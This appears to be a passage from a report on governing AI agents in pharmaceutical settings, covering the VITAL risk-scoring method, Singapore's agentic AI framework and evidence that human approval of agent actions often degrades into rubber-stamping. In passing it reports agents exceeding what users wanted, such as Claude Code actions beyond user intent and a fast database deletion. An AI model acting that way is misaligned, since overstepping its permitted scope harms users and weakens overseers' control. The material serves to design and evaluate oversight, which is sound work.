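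The ladder makes this disagreement likely because it combines how independently an agent works with what it can affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) puts these on separate five-level scales. An agent that monitors new laws and posts summaries without supervision can be highly autonomous but have little power to do damage, because it can only read its sources. An agent that updates official records on a person's command has little autonomy but more power to do damage. The paper also treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. VITAL's site-selection example rates reversibility as low-risk partly because people can reject the ranking before opening a site, so the score includes human review when it should leave it out.

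Multiplying ranks also creates a mathematical problem. Level 8 is above level 4, but nothing shows that it is twice as risky. An agent that applies fixed rules scores 9 if its actions are hard to reverse and explain ($4 \times 1.5 \times 1.5$). An agent that balances competing goals also scores 9 if its actions are transparent and easy to undo. Both agents are rated Moderate, but they could fail in very different ways.

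Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, found this flaw in an older method, which multiplies scores for severity, probability and the chance of detecting a failure. Two hospital teams had used it to assess the handling of two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' incident reports, and the teams' scores did not correlate significantly with the reports. That comparison is weak because there were only 22 relevant reports and staff don't report every mistake, but the mathematical objection doesn't depend on the reports.

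Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the factors may interact. Poor transparency may matter more when an action is hard to reverse, for example, but in the formula it always raises the score by the same percentage. They describe the formula as a decision aid and call for studies of other ways to combine the factors.

The formula also has no term for the probability of a failure. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), a standard text in the drug industry, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under VITAL, two agents with the same permissions get the same score even if one makes ten times as many mistakes. This is defensible when the company is deciding how much to test, because it doesn't yet know the error rate. Once it has test results, it should use them to estimate the remaining risk.

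No trial has yet shown that different assessors would give an agent the same VITAL score. This is a known weakness of risk assessment in the industry. FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023), a notice about the revised guideline, lists "high levels of subjectivity in risk assessments" among the reasons for the revision. Other scoring methods for AI have had mixed results:

- In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for agents, eight people rated threats with a detailed rubric. Their ratings gave the same severity band as the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases.
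- In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on only 60% of 30 scores, but were within one level on 97%. They often disagreed when documents described a control but nothing showed that the system enforced it.

The trial-design agent would still be Very High at level 8. A one-level difference could change the disease-analysis agent's category, because its score of 10.0 is exactly on the threshold between Moderate and High.

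Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The main measures could be whether assessors agree, how long approval takes, and how many known kinds of failure the tests detect. They also propose changing an agent's model, tools or permissions and asking assessors to score it again without telling them which changes should matter. That would be a good test, because a useful method should change the score when an agent gains write access but not when it receives a trivial update.

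The evaluation is unlikely to show whether VITAL reduces incidents. If each agent has a serious incident once every two years on average, five agents would have about four in 18 months, and a fall to two could easily be due to chance. The evaluation would also take place at two of the companies that developed the method, so assessors elsewhere should repeat it.

Those companies have a commercial interest in the result. AstraZeneca funded the work and built two of the four example agents. IQVIA's *The Future Is Agentic* advertises life-science agents that run on NVIDIA technology, and Shah's *IQVIA and NVIDIA Harmonize to Accelerate Clinical Research and Commercialization* announces several that the two companies developed together. A widely accepted way to approve agents would help all three companies. Their experience is valuable because people who build agents know many of the ways agents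 fail, but it doesn't replace an independent trial.

### Who is responsible for each part

Burugupalli and colleagues argue that each party should be responsible for the parts of the system's architecture that it controls. The last column shows how this applies to the repair agent.

| Party | Main responsibilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Running the model, documenting releases and fixing security flaws | Tell customers about a new version |
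| Infrastructure provider | Deployment tools, resource limits and resilience | Keep the agent's computing environment available |
| Implementer | Connecting the agent's parts, data and tools, and recording its actions | Give the agent a narrow account and keep complete logs |
| Sponsor | Intended use, suitable data, training, oversight and accepting the risk | Decide whether the agent may work on a laboratory server |

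Within the company, the quality and governance departments approve the validation plan, the remaining risk and the rules for retesting.

This division is useful for assigning work, but a single failure can involve several parties. Suppose an update to the language model makes the repair agent more likely to treat old instrument files as rubbish, and the agent deletes some. The model provider may have described the update poorly, the implementer may have given the agent permission to delete, and the sponsor may have failed to retest the agent. Each can say the others could have prevented the loss. The parties should agree in advance who approves updates, who can stop the agent and who keeps the logs. VITAL does not override their contracts, and terms like Cursor's can leave the customer with most of the cost.

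Dividing the work doesn't relieve the sponsor of its duty to the regulator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulated companies have always been responsible for their staff, but that agents are less predictable than employees. An agent from an outside developer may also accept more or less risk than its user would, and the user may find this hard to detect or correct.

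Burugupalli and colleagues want regulatory guidance to specify who is accountable for matters such as data sources, permissions, incident response and changes. That could help a small sponsor whose supplier refuses to accept these duties in a contract.

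## Human approval of agent actions: Singapore's framework and the evidence

Under VITAL, human approval counts as a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. Singapore's government has published guidance on how to organise such reviews. Evidence from 2026 suggests that these reviews often fail because people who approve many requests stop examining them closely.

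### Singapore's framework

The guidance is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The government launched the first version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry announcement. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents. It has four parts:

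1. **Limit the risk in advance.** The company decides whether the task suits an agent at all, based on how likely a mistake is and how much damage it could do. It then applies least privilege and gives the agent an identity of its own that links it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. As a rule, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.
2. **Make people accountable.** The company divides responsibility among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and uses contracts to settle what its suppliers must do. It also decides which actions need a person's approval.
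3. **Use technical controls.** The company should block forbidden tools in software instead of relying on written instructions. It should also test the agent's whole workflow, release it gradually and monitor it in use.
4. **Help users act responsibly.** Users should know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who work with agents also need training, and enough practice to do the job themselves if the agent fails.

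One of IMDA's case studies comes from MSD, the drug company known as Merck in the United States. MSD sorts its agents into five levels by factors such as what they can do, what data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need a technical review and testing. MSD is building software to enforce its rules while agents run, and plans to have it running before it allows the higher levels of autonomy. By default, it also confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that software.

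This is a rare public account of how a drug company controls its agents. It doesn't give the number of agents at each level or any evidence of how well the controls work.

### When a person must approve

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment;
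- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions beyond a limit that the user has set, such as purchases above a certain price.

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, since a reviewer may struggle to find the important line in a long log. The reviewer may need to edit an agent's proposed plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for the decision. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action by default.

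Dayos, a company that sells business automation, used a similar approach for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user's confirmation; a reviewer regularly audits a sample |
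| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing, because people handle these |

Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which would be a mistake in many drug company systems. An administrator can withdraw someone's access to unpublished trial results, but that person may already have read them. A drug company would need to sort requests by the data involved as well as by type.

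The Singapore Consensus, a separate agreement on AI safety priorities from an international meeting in May 2026, recommends that companies relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. For example, Dayos could move a type of request from the middle tier to the first after enough successful repairs.

It is difficult to decide how many actions are enough. If an agent completes 3,000 similar actions without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% go wrong. But if its agents take 2,000 such actions a day, they could still make two mistakes a day. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform with a new model or different tools.

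A clean approval record is weak evidence of reliability if reviewers approve nearly everything out of habit. The company should therefore have someone else check a random sample of approved actions, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

### The workload

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one:

$$2{,}000 \times 2 = 4{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 67 \text{ hours}$$

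This would take more than eight people working eight-hour days without a break. One person working alone would have about 14 seconds per action.

Requiring approval for only some actions makes the work more manageable. If 30% needed approval, as in Dayos's middle tier, the reviews would still take 20 hours a day. If only 2% did, one person could spend ten minutes on each of the 40 requests and finish in under seven hours. The number of checkpoints therefore largely determines how carefully anyone can review each action.

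### Whether reviewers notice danger

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated checker called auto mode the default for many users of its coding tool, Claude Code. The tool had previously asked users to approve actions one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The 97% figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. If 2% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 98%. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. These measures could reveal a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds, but they can't show how many dangerous requests the reviewer missed.

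Anthropic tested that directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each worked on a coding task in a test environment, the software replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

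Adding the testers to auto mode would have helped very little. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), well below their overall rate. So a company can't assume that people will catch the dangerous actions that software misses.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer on a live system. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since users may get more done with fewer interruptions. Even if reviewers in a real company caught dangerous commands at three times the experiment's rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

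Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of sessions may have covered different work.

The checker did worse in an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

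Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study from February, before auto mode became the default. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message.)

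These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted when they needed to.

### Automation bias and rare faults

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. This may be partly due to automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer or to assume all is well because it hasn't raised an alarm.

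The typical size of the code changes stayed the same, so simpler work doesn't explain the higher approval rate for agent-written code well. A general drop in standards doesn't explain it well either, because approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period. But the higher rate doesn't prove that reviewers let more faults through, since they may have learned from experience which kinds of agent-written code were sound.

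Better agents may make this problem worse. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, links Anthropic's results to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when an automated system rarely fails, its supervisors get little practice at noticing or handling failures. The post also cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of events the aid failed to flag, while people without one missed 3%.

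An example with assumed numbers illustrates the effect on an agent's reviewers. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 1% of them are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones. They see 20 dangerous actions a day and miss four. The company then buys a better agent, which takes only one dangerous action in 10,000. Reviewers now see one every five days, and their catch rate falls to 14%, about the same as Anthropic's testers.

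The better agent is still much safer, because only about one dangerous action gets through every six days. But the reviewers now prevent only about one every five weeks, while doing the same 67 hours of work a day. Better agents therefore weaken the case for reviewing every action, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the dangerous ones.

### Approve, monitor or set limits beforehand

Companies could respond to this evidence by keeping human approval for every consequential action, monitoring agents and intervening when necessary, or setting limits beforehand so that fewer actions need review.

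Approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, and change control already requires it for validated systems. But the evidence from Claude Code suggests that reviewers may approve the actions they are meant to stop. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* also cites research on software teams in which approval by an outside committee was associated with slower delivery but not fewer failed changes.

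Supporters of approval can reply that these failures come from badly designed review. People do seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how well they spot danger. The difference does suggest that a company should ask people to approve a complete repair plan instead of each of its 30 commands.

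Monitoring avoids most approval requests, but an agent can do serious damage before anyone reacts, as happened in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. People are also poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that began in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people's ability to detect occasional signals dropped sharply within half an hour.

Monitoring works better if software does it continuously and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Claude Code's checker, for example, hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company can also delay deletions, as Railway does. These measures work best for actions that software can recognise as dangerous, such as deleting a database. Software is less likely to detect that an agent has chosen the wrong statistical cut-off for an experiment.

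In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for setting an agent's limits before it acts. Under their proposal, the person responsible for the agent specifies its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask for help. The agent works within those limits. Afterwards, the person inspects what it did and revises the limits.

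An obvious weakness is that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. A detailed list of limits could make its author feel more in control than they are, especially if the agent doesn't reliably follow it. Baum and colleagues accept that the first version will be incomplete, so their method includes inspection and revision. They also argue that a company should postpone using a high-risk agent if its limits can't reliably guide its behaviour, or if people can't inspect what it does.

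They add that the person who sets the limits must answer for the results by explaining them to those affected, even if that person isn't to blame. Separating accountability from blame is reasonable, as long as the company also gives that person the power to change the agent.

### Small actions that add up to harm

Harm can also build up from many small actions that each look harmless. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, though the leader never intended to neglect them. Requiring human approval for each refusal might not have prevented this, because each one was reasonable.

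Something similar could happen on a drug company's laboratory server. Suppose the server keeps its audit trail for 400 days. Whenever the disk fills up, the agent proposes keeping the trail for one day less, and an engineer approves because one day seems trivial. After 40 approvals, the server keeps the trail for only 360 days, although company policy requires a full year.

Two changes would help here:

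- **Limit the total.** The software should refuse to keep the audit trail for less than a year, however small each step is.
- **Show the whole change.** The engineer should see that the agent wants to reduce the period from 400 days to 364, as well as from 365 to 364.

A limit on the total works only if someone has thought to count the right thing. The research leader probably wouldn't have set a quota for declined students before noticing the problem. The company therefore also needs periodic reviews, like the one that exposed an AI tool's wrong fault ratings at a packaging site. Each review must happen before the harm becomes permanent. If the server deletes old records every night, an annual review would be too late.

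Limits and later inspection are therefore more useful than individual approvals for preventing slow, cumulative harm. Approval is more useful for a single action that would be hard to undo, provided reviewers get few enough requests to examine each one properly.

### What a reviewer needs

IMDA adds a fourth condition to VITAL's three, competence, which means having enough expertise to judge the agent's actions. The table applies all four conditions to a chemist who approves a batch of compounds for synthesis and an engineer who approves a repair at night.

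| Condition | Chemist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The structures, reactions, quantities and hazards, and whether the scoring models are reliable for these molecules | The evidence for the diagnosis, the exact change, how to undo it and which records it could affect |
| Authority | Can remove a compound or refuse the whole batch | Can refuse the repair even if the service stays down |
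| Time | Hours, and the batch can usually wait | Perhaps only minutes |
| Competence | Knowledge of the reactions, with a specialist's help on toxicity | Knowledge of this system and recent practice at repairing it |

The chemist's situation is easier. Suppose an agent proposes 24 compounds for a robot to make the next day. At five minutes each, the review takes two hours, and a one-day delay does little harm. The chemists who caught the DMSO problem in the Molecule.one project had similar advantages.

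The most likely weakness is that the chemist won't have enough information. If the list shows only structures and predicted solubilities, the chemist could miss that the scoring model had no training data in that range, as in MAGI's GSK-S1 campaign. The agent should mark such predictions and any reactions that the laboratory hasn't run before. The chemist also has to be able to refuse a batch in practice. If refusing means losing the robot for a month, the chemist will be under strong pressure to approve.

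The engineer may meet none of the four conditions. At 3 a.m., the agent sends a message saying it has found the cause of a fault and requesting approval to restore an earlier version of a program. The engineer has just woken up, looks after dozens of systems and hasn't repaired this one by hand for a year. Approving the request without checking it would also let the engineer go back to sleep sooner.

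A better message would include the strongest evidence against the diagnosis and explain what would happen if nobody acted before morning. IMDA's rule of refusing by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If nothing serious would happen, the repair should wait. If waiting could cause data loss, the agent should use a stopgap that the company has approved in advance, like the extra storage for the laboratory server.

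On a validated server, the engineer may not have the authority to approve the change alone. A second approver, like the one AWS now requires for production access, would help if that person examined the evidence independently, but would add little if they were also tired and trusted the first engineer.

Even meeting all four conditions may not be enough. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, although they could read it and had the power to refuse it, and many should have been able to recognise the danger as professionals. A company should therefore test its reviewers with planted dangerous requests, as it might plant errors in batch records, and use software to ensure that approving them has no effect.

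If a reviewer catches 20 out of 20 such requests, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate is at least 86%. If reviewers miss most of them, the company should reduce the number of approval requests or narrow the agent's permissions, because telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix the problem.
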